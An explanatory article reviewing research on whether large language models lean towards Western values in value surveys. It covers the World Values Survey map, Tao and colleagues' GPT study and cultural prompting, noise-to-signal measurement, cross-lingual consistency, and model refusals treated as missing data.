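# Does cultural bias in language models persist across languages, longer conversations and different questionnaires?

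## The finding that language models lean towards Western values

A large language model is a computer program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT and similar assistants run on such models. When researchers ask these models, in English, questions from international surveys of values, the answers resemble those of people in Finland, the Netherlands or Australia much more than those of people in Jordan or Ghana. This is usually called cultural bias, which means that a model's answers are systematically closer to the measured values of some populations than to those of others. Cultural alignment is how close a model's answers are to those of one named population.

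The standard demonstration that language models lean towards Western values is *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; final version in PNAS Nexus, 2024), a study of five OpenAI models. The researchers asked each question separately, in English, and requested only a short answer in a fixed format. But people use these models in many languages, often at length, and rarely to fill in a questionnaire. This raises the question of how much of the result would hold in another language, in a longer conversation or with a different set of questions.

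A prompt is the text that a person or program sends to the model. A system prompt is a separate instruction, usually from the developer, that comes before the user's message and sets how the model should respond. Temperature controls how random the model's answers are. At zero, the model picks the most likely next word at every step, so the same prompt produces nearly the same answer each time. A turn is one user message and the model's reply.

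### How researchers measure the values of a country

The World Values Survey (WVS) began in 1981 and covers almost 120 societies, with nearly 95% of the world's population. Interviewers put a standardised questionnaire to a representative national sample in each society, on topics including religion, family, work, politics and national identity. According to the catalogue entry at IHSN, a network for household surveys, national teams must cover all residents from 18 to 85, citizens or not, and should preferably draw a full probability sample. The European University Institute (EUI) lists seven waves, the latest from 2017 to 2022. A sister programme, the European Values Study (EVS), shares many of the questions. According to the World Values Survey Association's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2021 Dataset* (2020), the two organisations agreed to collect data jointly from 2017. Researchers call the merged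 data the Integrated Values Surveys (IVS).

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced the answers to hundreds of questions in a hundred countries to a map with two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. In *Changing Mass Priorities*, Inglehart and Welzel (2010) connect it with the move from farming to industry. People in agrarian societies put more weight on religion, national pride, obedience and respect for authority. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values. People whose lives are insecure give priority to order, economic security and conformity, while those who grew up taking survival for granted care more about participation, trust, tolerance and quality of life. Rich countries tend to be in the upper right of the map. Religious history also affects where countries fall, so Protestant Europe, Catholic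 Europe, the English-speaking countries and the Confucian-influenced societies form separate clusters.

The coordinates come from answers to ten questions. Respondents say how happy they are, whether most people can be trusted, whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, whether they have signed a petition or might sign one, and how proud they are of their nationality. They rate from 1 to 10 how important God is in their lives and how justifiable they find homosexuality and abortion. They also choose the two most important aims for their country from a list of four (keeping order, giving people more say, fighting rising prices and protecting free speech) and, from another list, up to five qualities that children should learn at home, such as independence, obedience or religious faith.

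These ten questions form a battery, a fixed set that researchers score together. Because the answers use different scales, the analyst first standardises them. For each question, she subtracts the average over all respondents from each person's answer and divides by the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. A value of +1 then means one standard deviation above average, whether the scale ran to 4 or to 10.

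Next comes principal component analysis. Answers to the ten questions tend to go together: people who find God very important in their lives are also likelier to call abortion unjustifiable. The analysis finds the weighted sum of the ten answers that captures as much as possible of the variation between people, and then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what is left. A rotation then turns the two axes so that each question counts heavily on one and little on the other, which makes them easier to interpret. With z₁ to z₁₀ for a person's standardised answers and a and b for the two sets of weights, the coordinates are

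horizontal = 1.81 × (a₁z₁ + … + a₁₀z₁₀) + 0.38

vertical = 1.61 × (b₁z₁ + … + b₁₀z₁₀) − 0.01

The constants only stretch and shift the result to the scale of the official map. A country's position is the average of its respondents' coordinates. To place a language model, researchers apply the same averages, standard deviations and weights, calculated only from the human data, to its ten answers. The resulting coordinates are the model's cultural position.

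Researchers look for the national average closest to a language model's answers. Inglehart and Welzel argue that national averages are meaningful because countries differ widely and keep their relative positions for a long time. The share of people who call God very important ranges from 98% in the most traditional countries to 3% in the most secular. From one survey wave to the next, countries' scores correlate at 0.95 on the survival/self-expression axis and 0.92 on the traditional/secular-rational axis. They note that a single Italian can fall anywhere on the map, although the Italian average sits well apart from most others. A language model gives one set of answers, as a single respondent does, so one model near Finland would prove little. The finding deserves to be taken seriously because different models, under different wordings, repeatedly fall in the same part of the map.

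### Two other ways to measure values

The map is one instrument among several, and a model's apparent leaning could depend on the choice. Geert Hofstede, a Dutch organisational anthropologist, compared IBM employees in 40 national subsidiaries and in 1980 described the differences between countries as positions on a handful of dimensions. His Values Survey Module (VSM) is a set of questions for other researchers to insert in their own surveys. The current version, Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), has 24 questions on values and circumstances, for instance how important job security would be in an ideal job, or how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss. Four questions feed each of six dimensions:

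- **Individualism**: people look after themselves and their immediate families only (the opposite is collectivism).
- **Power distance**: the less powerful accept and expect an unequal distribution of power.
- **Masculinity**: society prefers achievement, assertiveness and material reward (the opposite is femininity).
- **Uncertainty avoidance**: people feel uncomfortable in ambiguous situations.
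- **Long-term orientation**: society encourages thrift and education as preparation for the future.
- **Indulgence**: society lets people freely satisfy their desire for enjoyment.

The scores come from simple arithmetic on group averages. A group's individualism score, for example, is higher when its members care more about interesting work and time for personal life than about job security and a job that family and friends respect.

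VSM results need more caution than WVS results. Hofstede insisted that only matched samples can be compared, meaning groups of people who are alike in every measurable respect except nationality, and it is hard to say which human group would match a language model. The reliability of the scales is also doubtful. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, gave three of them to 22,863 people, mostly students, in 57 countries and computed Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that shows whether the questions in a scale vary together. Researchers usually want at least 0.70, but individualism reached 0.04, indulgence 0.31 and power distance −0.71. If the four questions on power distance do not vary together among humans, a strange power-distance score from a model may have more to do with the questionnaire than with the model. Asking the questions in other languages adds another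 problem, because the official page, Geert Hofstede's *VSM 2013*, offers volunteers' translations without quality control.

In *Basic Human Values*, Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, uses motives to distinguish ten values that people in all cultures recognise: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for those close to one) and universalism (care for all people and for nature). He arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, are compatible, while values on opposite sides conflict because acting on one gets in the way of the other. Someone who seeks novelty, for example, will find it hard to preserve old customs. The circle has two main contrasts: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. Schwartz reports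 evidence for this structure from 67 nations. Researchers can therefore test whether a language model's answers show the same conflicts as human answers, as well as which country's answers they are closest to.

### What Tao and colleagues found

Tao and colleagues rebuilt the Inglehart-Welzel map from the survey waves of 2005 to 2022, with 393,536 individual responses from 112 countries and territories. They had to exclude Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, where at least one of the ten questions had no valid answers, which reduced the total to 107. All five have Muslim majorities, so the gaps are in the part of the world that turned out to be furthest from the models. The map's two axes captured 39% of the variation in people's answers, so it leaves out most of the differences between respondents.

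The researchers tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released between May 2020 and May 2024. These models are now old, and a 2026 replication covered twelve models. Each prompt began with a description of the respondent: "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." The question, the answer options and an instruction to reply in a fixed format followed. Small changes of wording can alter a model's answer, so the researchers used ten versions of the description. They combined "average", "typical" or no adjective with "human being", "person" or "individual", and added "world citizen" as a tenth. GPT-3 received only the first wording, because OpenAI withdrew the model before the researchers could try the others. They set the temperature to zero, did not repeat identical prompts, and averaged each model's coordinates over the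 wordings. None of the prompts named a country or culture, so the researchers recorded each model's default answers, in a single turn with no earlier conversation.

The measure of bias was the straight-line distance on the map between the model and each country. GPT-4o was closest to Finland (0.20) and Andorra (0.21), and furthest from Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden, GPT-4-turbo to the Netherlands and GPT-4 to Australia, and all three were also furthest from Jordan. Although the models lean towards Western values, the United States, where OpenAI built them, was not among the three nearest countries for any of the four.

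All five models leaned clearly towards self-expression, but they differed on the axis from traditional to secular values. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o gave more secular answers, GPT-4-turbo gave more traditional ones, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the world average. Answers on this axis showed no trend over the four years. The evidence for a stable Western lean is therefore stronger for tolerance and trust than for religion and authority.

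Any default answer will suit some populations better than others, because no single point can lie close to both Finland and Jordan. But a default near the middle of the map would be moderately far from most countries, and these models sat well off to one side. Tao and colleagues could not establish why, but they suggest as possible causes the English prompts, the make-up of the training text and the values of a development team in the United States. They also suspect the human feedback used to train GPT-3.5-turbo, in which OpenAI adjusted the model according to people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI has disclosed little about how it trained the later models, and Tao and colleagues call their explanation of the differences between models speculation.

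### Telling the model where it comes from

Tao and colleagues then tried a remedy they call cultural prompting, which tells the model to answer as a person from a named country. They changed the description to "You are an average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand", and did the same for each of the 107 countries and territories, again in ten wordings for every model except GPT-3. The technique is free and works in any language. The alternatives they considered are less practical. Fine-tuning, which means further training on local text, takes resources that few people have. Switching the prompt language doesn't help someone who has to write in English but wants to express their own culture's values, and it can't single out one country when many share a language, as with Arabic or Spanish.

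Naming the country reduced the average distance for every model:

| Model | Mean distance, default answer | Mean distance, cultural prompting | Countries and territories that came closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

In the default column, GPT-4o was on average about as far from the world's countries as GPT-3 had been, but the models' response to instructions improved. Instructions brought GPT-3 a little closer to most countries, and the average gain was three or four times as large with the three newest models. The most striking case is Jordan, where GPT-4o's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, so the model could produce answers close to those of Jordanians when the prompt asked for them.

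The remaining distance of 1.57 is still large. Tao and colleagues point out that it is roughly the distance on the map between GPT-4o's default position and Uruguay. For 29% of countries, cultural prompting with GPT-4o left the distance unchanged or increased it. Finland's distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43, Andorra's from 0.21 to 2.26, Switzerland's from 0.45 to 2.48 and Luxembourg's from 0.59 to 2.72. These countries started so close that they had little room to improve, but that alone does not explain an increase of two units or more. It looks as if GPT-4o's default answers resembled those of Finns even though the model did not represent Finns accurately. Cultural prompting also failed outside Europe, with Taiwan's distance rising from 2.40 to 3.94.

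A prompt can also give the model an identity unrelated to nationality. Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, kept the map and the ten questions but told the model that it worked in one of 234 occupations, such as accountant or nurse. They tested two models from Meta, one from Google and two from OpenAI, all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. Averaged over the five models, most fields of work stayed on the self-expression side of the map, with a dense group around Protestant Europe. Jobs in auditing, insurance and security moved up towards the Confucian countries, and religious occupations moved down towards more traditional values. So the lean is not limited to the GPT series that Tao and colleagues tested, and it largely persists when the prompt assigns an occupation but names no country.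 All three developers are American, however, so the study doesn't show whether models from other countries have the same lean.

### Why it matters to users outside the West

People use these models to write emails, posts and essays. Tao and colleagues worry that users may unintentionally express more trust in strangers, or more support for gender equality, than they would unaided, and that coworkers may read this as a sign that the user does not fit in. They also cite evidence that writing with a model whose output favours one opinion can shift the user's views, at least for a while.

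Health advice is a more pressing case. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models received the same information about a person in English and in Chinese. When prompted in English, they rated the person's depression as more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist. Someone who speaks both languages could therefore get different advice depending on which one they use. *Implicit bias in digital health* reports that models represent the health attitudes of internet users, and of people in highly connected countries, more accurately than those of other people. The likely cause is the training data. According to *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world*, the Data Provenance Initiative examined more than 1,800 data sets and found that creators in Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2%.

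How much the bias should worry a user in Amman or Accra depends on whether it persists in their own language and conversations. A bias that appears only when someone asks ten survey questions in English would matter little to them, but one that persists in Arabic after an hour of talk about a family quarrel affects the advice they get.

### The limits of the original test

Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the bias may depend on their use of English. They cite earlier work, covering 14 countries and languages, which found that changing the language did not align models' answers with national surveys. But a model's answers could change a lot in Arabic and still be far from Jordan's survey results, so this finding doesn't show whether the Western lean persists across languages. Other researchers have since asked models the same survey questions in many languages.

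They make a similar concession about phrasing. Their ten wordings changed only the description of the respondent. The survey questions, answer options and required reply format stayed the same. They also used only the ten questions that Inglehart and Welzel had selected because they separate human populations well. A model whose answers to those ten questions resemble Finns' answers might look different on Hofstede's dimensions or Schwartz's values, or when it can answer in its own words.

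Lastly, Tao and colleagues warn that although people's answers to the WVS correlate with what they do in real life, the same may not be true of a language model, which may arrive at its answers by quite different means. They call for tests with longer texts and more complicated tasks. An ordinary conversation also differs from their test because, by the tenth turn, the user may have mentioned a home town, a religion or a disagreement with the model's last reply. Any of these could shift the next answer away from the default that the survey recorded.

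## What it means for a measured position to persist

The claim that a model's cultural bias persists in Arabic can be true in one sense and false in another. It may mean that the model's coordinates on the map are the same as in English. It may mean only that the model still leans the same way, with answers on the self-expression side of the map, or closer to Finland's than to Jordan's. Or it may mean that the model is still as far from Arabic speakers as it was in English.

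GPT-4o's default answers in English lie 4.10 units from Jordan. As a hypothetical example, if asking the questions in Arabic moved its position 1.5 units straight towards Jordan, its coordinates would change considerably and the gap would narrow. But 2.60 units would remain, which is more than GPT-4o's average distance from the world's countries in English (2.42). Whether the model still leans the same way has to be checked separately, against another country. GPT-4o started 0.20 units from Finland, so after the move it would be between 1.30 and 1.70 units from Finland, still closer than to Jordan. A move of 2.5 units would reverse that, leaving the model 1.60 units from Jordan and at least 2.30 from Finland.

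The direction of a move matters as much as its size. If Arabic shifted GPT-4o by 1.5 units at right angles to the line towards Jordan, the coordinates would change by as much as before, but the gap would grow slightly, to 4.37. A large change between languages is therefore not evidence that a model has adapted to its users. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports a real case. Models' moral judgements varied with the prompt language, but they rarely matched native speakers' own scores on a questionnaire about moral values. For instance, how much the speakers cared about preventing harm did not significantly predict the models' decisions in any language.

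Some studies measure the order of the models instead. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action, one more secular or more emancipative than the other. Eleven of the models also received the scenarios in Russian. Switching to Russian changed the share of secular or emancipative choices by about 0.03 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ranking of the models stayed much the same (rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.90 on the two axes). The model's role in the scenario had a far larger effect. Averaged over all models, the share was 0.57 when the model acted for a user and 0.80 when it judged someone else's behaviour. Didenko and colleagues therefore distinguish a stable ranking from a stable score. If every model moved two units towards Jordan, for example, their ranking would not change. Neither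 finding can show how far the models are from a human population here, because no humans answered the scenarios.

### Why consistency and alignment are rival goals

On the map, no model can both keep the same values in every language and fully match the values of the people it is talking to, though both goals sound reasonable. GPT-4o's distances imply that Finland and Jordan are at least 3.90 units apart (4.10 minus 0.20). If a model has identical coordinates in Finnish and Arabic, its distances from the two countries therefore add up to at least 3.90, an average of at least 1.95, wherever its developer places it. To match both populations, the model would have to move at least 3.90 units when the language changes, which a consistency test would count as a severe failure.

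Researchers have argued for each goal. In *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) describe a user who has told the model he is British. Asked an ambiguous question about literature, the model may answer Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish. The researchers regard this as a failure to follow instructions, since the user is the same person in both languages. They put multiple-choice questions about everyday life to three open-weight models in eight languages and measured agreement between the languages on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement. Stating the user's nationality raised agreement only slightly, from 0.31, 0.41 and 0.58 to averages of 0.32, 0.42 and 0.62.

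Resck and colleagues also point out that consistency alone has little value. A model that gives a Mexican user the American answer in all eight languages is perfectly consistent, but it ignores the information the user gave.

In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025), Han, Agrawal and Briakou consider the opposite case, in which a question states no identity but the right answer depends on where the person lives. Their example is the emergency number, where answering "911" in every language would be consistent but dangerous. They applied four methods that make a model process different languages more similarly. In six languages, all four improved general knowledge on average and worsened answers to questions about local customs. The method with the largest loss on the local questions lost 3.4 percentage points there and gained 1.9 on the general ones.

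The two papers are compatible, because they differ more in which user they assume than in what they think models should do. If the prompt identifies the user, the language should not change the answer. If it doesn't, the language is a clue to where the user lives, but someone who writes in Arabic may well be a student in Berlin. With default prompts like those of Tao and colleagues, a shift between languages is therefore neither an error nor a success in itself, and researchers have to state beforehand whether they are testing for the same coordinates or for a smaller gap.

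### Noise from sampling and from wording

A researcher needs to know how far a model's position moves when nothing relevant has changed before she can attribute a shift of 1.5 units to Arabic. This movement includes sampling variance, which is the spread of the model's answers to the same prompt, and wording variance, which is the spread of its answers when she rephrases the prompt without changing the question.

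Some sampling variance remains even at temperature zero, the setting that Tao and colleagues used. Didenko and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different replies. In their own runs, where the model only had to choose between two options, the typical model repeated its choice about 99.5% of the time. But repeatable answers can conceal uncertainty. Suppose a model gives abortion a 10 with probability 0.51 and a 1 with probability 0.49. At temperature zero it answers 10 every time. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) used the World Values Survey in three languages and found that the choice between taking the most likely answer and sampling at random significantly affected how similar to people the models appeared, and he recommends taking dozens of samples.

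Human surveys are noisy too. In *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025), correlations between random samples of WVS respondents from the same country ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. The models' answers to differently worded prompts were much less consistent, even in English. This inconsistency complicates any claim that a new model is better aligned with a country, since a model's scores can improve just because its answers become more consistent.

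### Nguyen and Ahmad's test of the map

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) is the most direct attempt to find out how much of a map position is noise. Nguyen and Ahmad repeated Tao and colleagues' test on twelve models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, accessed through the developers' online interfaces (APIs), and nine small open-weight models that they ran themselves. Three of the nine belong to the Chinese Qwen2.5 family, and another, AceGPT-7B, had extra training on Arabic text. Their map uses the 88 countries with complete data on all ten questions.

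All prompts were in English. Nguyen and Ahmad kept the ten earlier descriptions of the respondent and wrote each in three tones. The standard tone was neutral. The friendly one invited the model to share its honest thoughts, and the combative one told it to answer directly and decisively. This gave thirty versions of the prompt for every question. Separately, they ran one fixed version ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices. For each model and question they then computed a noise-to-signal ratio (NSR):

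NSR = (sampling sd + wording sd) / between-model sd

Here sd is the standard deviation. The sampling sd comes from the ten seeds, the wording sd from the thirty prompts, and the between-model sd from the models' average answers to the question. On abortion, for example, GPT-4o's answers had a sampling sd of 1.03 points and a wording sd of about 0.98, while the between-model sd was 1.46. The ratio is (1.03 + 0.98) / 1.46, or 1.38. Nguyen and Ahmad regard an answer with a ratio above 1 as too noisy to be evidence of that model's culture.

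The ratio was above 1 for 49 (42%) of the 117 pairs of model and question where it could be computed. The highest was 5.56, for AceGPT-7B on abortion. The coordinates below are averages over the ten standard-tone prompts.

| Model | Horizontal (self-expression) | Vertical (secular) | Median NSR | Questions with NSR above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 1.14 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 0.00 | 2 of 10 |
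| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 1.10 | 5 of 10 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 0.99 | 5 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 0.71 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 1.54 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 0.25 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 1.65 | 9 of 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | none | none | 1.34 | 4 of 8 |
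| AceGPT-7B | none | none | 0.93 | 4 of 9 |

Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.41 map units, but Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. Both unusual tones tended to push models towards self-expression and secular values, and the combative tone raised the average vertical coordinate by 0.51. If switching to Arabic moved a model by 1.5 units, the shift would mean little for a model like Mistral-7B, which tone alone can move further, but a great deal for one like Qwen2.5-3B. A study of language therefore needs to compare each model's shift between languages with how much that model varies when only the wording changes.

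The questions also differed in reliability. The one on abortion had the highest median ratio (1.38), followed by the one on national aims (1.18), while the one on qualities for children had a median of 0.00. A small change in wording could change a question's ratio. In an earlier run, Nguyen and Ahmad had asked about "the role of God", partly to get around a refusal by AceGPT-7B, and that question was the noisiest of the ten, with a median of 1.45. When they returned to the survey's own wording, "How important is God", the median fell to 0.95.

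Despite this noise, all ten models with coordinates are on the self-expression side. Even if Mistral-7B's shift of 2.41 had gone entirely towards survival values, it would still have been at 1.25. The ten models are far from independent, since two come from OpenAI and three from one Chinese family, and small models often learn from the output of larger ones. Still, noise that makes individual coordinates doubtful does not change the direction of the lean on this axis. The models share no lean on the vertical axis, where they range from −1.72 to 3.96.

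Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that the Western lean may come more from the instrument, which maps ten English questions onto two axes, than from the training data. They point out that Chinese models share the lean and that Arabic training did not place AceGPT-7B near the Arab countries. This evidence is weak because AceGPT-7B is one small model, received its questions in English, and has no valid position. They leave open whether the lean would persist in other languages, in longer interactions or with other questions.

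### How a shared lean raises the ratio

The NSR divides by the spread between models, so it rises sharply when all models give nearly the same answer, even if each model's answer hardly varies. In a hypothetical example, two panels of four models rate how justifiable homosexuality is on the ten-point scale, and one country's national average is 3.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Average answers of the four models | 8.9, 9.0, 9.0, 9.1 | 2, 5, 7, 10 |
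| Between-model sd | 0.08 | 3.4 |
| Sampling sd + wording sd, for each model | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| NSR | 2.4 | 0.6 |

Every model in Panel A is about six points from the national average, and its answers vary by only a fraction of a point. This is about the clearest possible evidence of a shared bias, and all four models fail the test. In Panel B, the answers vary by about a point with each change of seed or wording, and the models fall on both sides of the national average, yet all four pass.

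Psychologists know this problem from experiments on people. In the Stroop task, participants name the colour of the ink a word is printed in, and they find blue ink harder to name when the word is "red". According to *Reliability and statistical power*, this effect is easy to demonstrate in small samples but often has low test-retest reliability. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) explain in *The reliability paradox* that this happens because a task that affects nearly everyone in the same way leaves few stable differences between people to measure.

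The NSR is the right measure for finding out whether GPT-4o and Claude differ. *Signal and Noise* (2025) similarly defines a benchmark's signal as the spread between models, because developers use benchmarks to choose between models. The distance to Jordan is the natural comparison for the noise when the question is whether models in general are far from Jordanians. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, instead used the spread between countries, for 180 opinion questions with answers from 15 countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the countries had a standard deviation of 0.114, and cosmetic changes to the answer options often shifted the models' answers by more than that. Unreliable answers are therefore a problem even when the denominator does not depend on how much the models agree.

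The count of 49 also depends on how Nguyen and Ahmad combine the two sources of noise. They add the standard deviations, as a cautious upper bound. If the sources are independent, the combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squares, and GPT-4o-mini's ratio on national pride falls from 1.18 to 0.86. Applying this formula to the whole published table brings about a dozen of the 49 pairs below 1, so roughly a third of all pairs would still fail.

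The threshold applies to a single answer, but a model's position on the map is an average over ten wordings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes noise that shrinks with averaging, such as that from wordings and repeats, from the effects of temperature or scoring method, which shrink only when researchers average over different designs. If ten wordings behave like random draws with an sd of 1 point, the error in their average is about 0.3. Synonyms such as "person" and "individual" may well behave like that. Tone doesn't, because a combative prompt pushes many models in the same direction, and averaging over three tones gives the position for that mixture of tones. Repeating the same prompt more times would not help much either. Didenko and colleagues cite a model of measurement error in which going from 1 to 20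 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

### Small models, extreme coordinates and hidden noise

Eleven of the twelve models date from 2023 or 2024, and the nine open-weight ones have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards. The only recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, exceeded the threshold on one question out of ten, but a single model is weak evidence. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) covers newer models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and Kimi K2, and tested five versions of each prompt. The answers to a 40-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values varied by 9.3% of their average, while decisions in concrete scenarios varied by only 2.5%. Wording therefore still affects newer models, at least when they fill in questionnaires.

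Some of the coordinates are hard to take at face value. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, at 3.77 and 3.96 on the vertical axis, are so far above the countries that Nguyen and Ahmad left them off their map, which ends at 2.6. GPT-4o-mini, at 6.05 on the horizontal axis, is far beyond Finland and Sweden. One reason is that people within a country disagree, which keeps national averages away from the ends of the scale, while a model can give homosexuality a 10 every time, as GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B did. The calculation probably adds to the effect. Nguyen and Ahmad standardised the averages of countries, whereas Tao and colleagues standardised the answers of individuals. National averages vary less than individual answers, so the same extreme answer is more standard deviations from the middle under Nguyen and Ahmad's method. The shift of 2.41 units therefore should not be compared directly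 with GPT-4o's distance of 4.10 units from Jordan.

Two of these three outliers, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-3B, also have the lowest median ratio in the panel, 0.00. They repeatedly give the same answers, and those answers place them in positions that no human population occupies. Nguyen and Ahmad say that a low ratio shows that a measurement is repeatable, which it must be before anyone can ask whether it measures culture.

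The ratio can also hide instability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer on homosexuality in 25 of the 29 other versions of the prompt than it gave in the first. Its wording sd was 1.23 points, but the ratio was only 0.57 because the models differed widely on this question (an sd of 2.16).

The sampling sd is too low for the models behind APIs. Anthropic offers no way to set the random seed, so Nguyen and Ahmad ran Claude at deterministic settings and recorded a sampling sd of zero on every question. The OpenAI models accept a seed, but it does not fully control the randomness. There may also be an error in the other direction, because the paper gives the temperature of the thirty-prompt runs as zero in one place and, for API models, as the provider's default in another. If the default applied, random variation would have entered GPT-4o's wording sd too, and the sum would count some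 of it twice. This makes it hard to interpret the surprising gap between GPT-4o, with six questions above the threshold, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, with two.

### Refusals as missing data

Llama3.1-8B and AceGPT-7B have no coordinates because the map needs all ten answers. Llama3.1-8B declined the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all thirty prompts. In those runs, AceGPT-7B never gave a usable answer on national pride and gave only four out of thirty on the importance of God. Nguyen and Ahmad left such model-question pairs out of their totals. If they had counted a constant refusal as an answer with no variation, the models would have looked perfectly reliable on questions they refused to answer.

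The harm done by a missing answer depends on why it is missing. Statisticians call data "missing completely at random" when the gaps are unrelated to the question or to what the answer would have been. An analyst can then ignore them and lose only precision. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) found gaps of roughly this kind when five models filled in questionnaires about how students learn. Between 14% and 35% of the answers were missing, but the gaps showed no discernible pattern for LLaMa, the worst case. Refusals about abortion or national pride are different because they fall on the questions where countries disagree most, and those questions do the most to separate countries on the map.

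People avoid sensitive questions as well, and sometimes the same ones. In the European survey data behind *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), the typical respondent answered all 47 questions about values. People most often skipped the questions about where they stood between left and right (14.9%) and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment (13.2%). For each question, at least one language model refused outright to answer, so the researchers had to drop both from the main comparison. Dropping such questions leaves a less sensitive questionnaire, on which models and people may look more alike than they are.

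Replacing missing answers with a guess is risky when many are missing. Nguyen and Ahmad gave AceGPT-7B a neutral value for national pride, which placed it at about (0.5, 1.5), among countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe. They do not endorse this result, because the guess creates a stability that the model never showed. When few answers are missing, the choice of replacement hardly matters. In the scenarios of Didenko and colleagues, fewer than 2% of the English replies were unusable, mostly because they were blank or garbled, and replacing them with the most common answer left the agreement between rankings almost unchanged.

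Even rare refusals can leave a country without a position on the map if they cluster. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo to answer as people from each country, it declined only 32 of 2,140 prompts about homosexuality and abortion, but that was enough to remove Libya. Refusals could also distort a comparison between languages. If a model answers the question on homosexuality under all ten wordings in English but only two in Arabic, its Arabic position reflects only those two wordings for that question, and a shift on the map may reflect which answers are missing. A comparison between languages therefore needs to report the number of valid answers to each question in each language, alongside the coordinates.

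## Asking the same survey in other languages

Researchers have been translating value surveys for language models since at least 2023, and the early results conflict. Ayla Rigouts Terryn and Bram Bulté review them in *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025). Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2023) tested older models that could only fill in a missing word. They turned WVS and VSM questions into sentences in 13 languages, which a model completed by choosing, for example, whether time for home life was "important" or "unimportant". The answers differed between languages, but the differences didn't match those between the countries' survey results. Cao and colleagues (2023) asked an early version of ChatGPT to answer the VSM for specific cultures, both in English and in each culture's own language. Its answers were closest to American ones overall, but using the local language generally brought them closer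 to that culture's answers.

AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) compared four models with survey respondents from Egypt and the United States, using prompts in Arabic and English that described a respondent's age, sex, class and education. All four models were closer to the Americans, and switching to Arabic did not consistently bring them closer to the Egyptians. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) found that larger models' answers were fairly consistent across translations and paraphrases, though less so on controversial topics. The two findings are compatible, since a model that gives much the same answers in Arabic as in English will resemble Americans in both. AlKhamissi's result is harder to reconcile with Cao's finding that using the local language narrowed the gap.

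Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, gave the VSM to six open-weight models in English and Chinese. Each prompt described one of 54 respondents, who differed in nationality, age and sex. The answers differed notably between the two languages, but within one language they changed little with the respondent, and the simulated nations were much more alike than real ones. Two of the smaller models gave so many unusable replies in Chinese (24% in the worse case) that the researchers let them answer the Chinese questions in English. For these models, the language of the prompt seems to have mattered more than the nationality stated in it, though most later studies suggest the opposite.

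### Sixty-three questions in eleven languages

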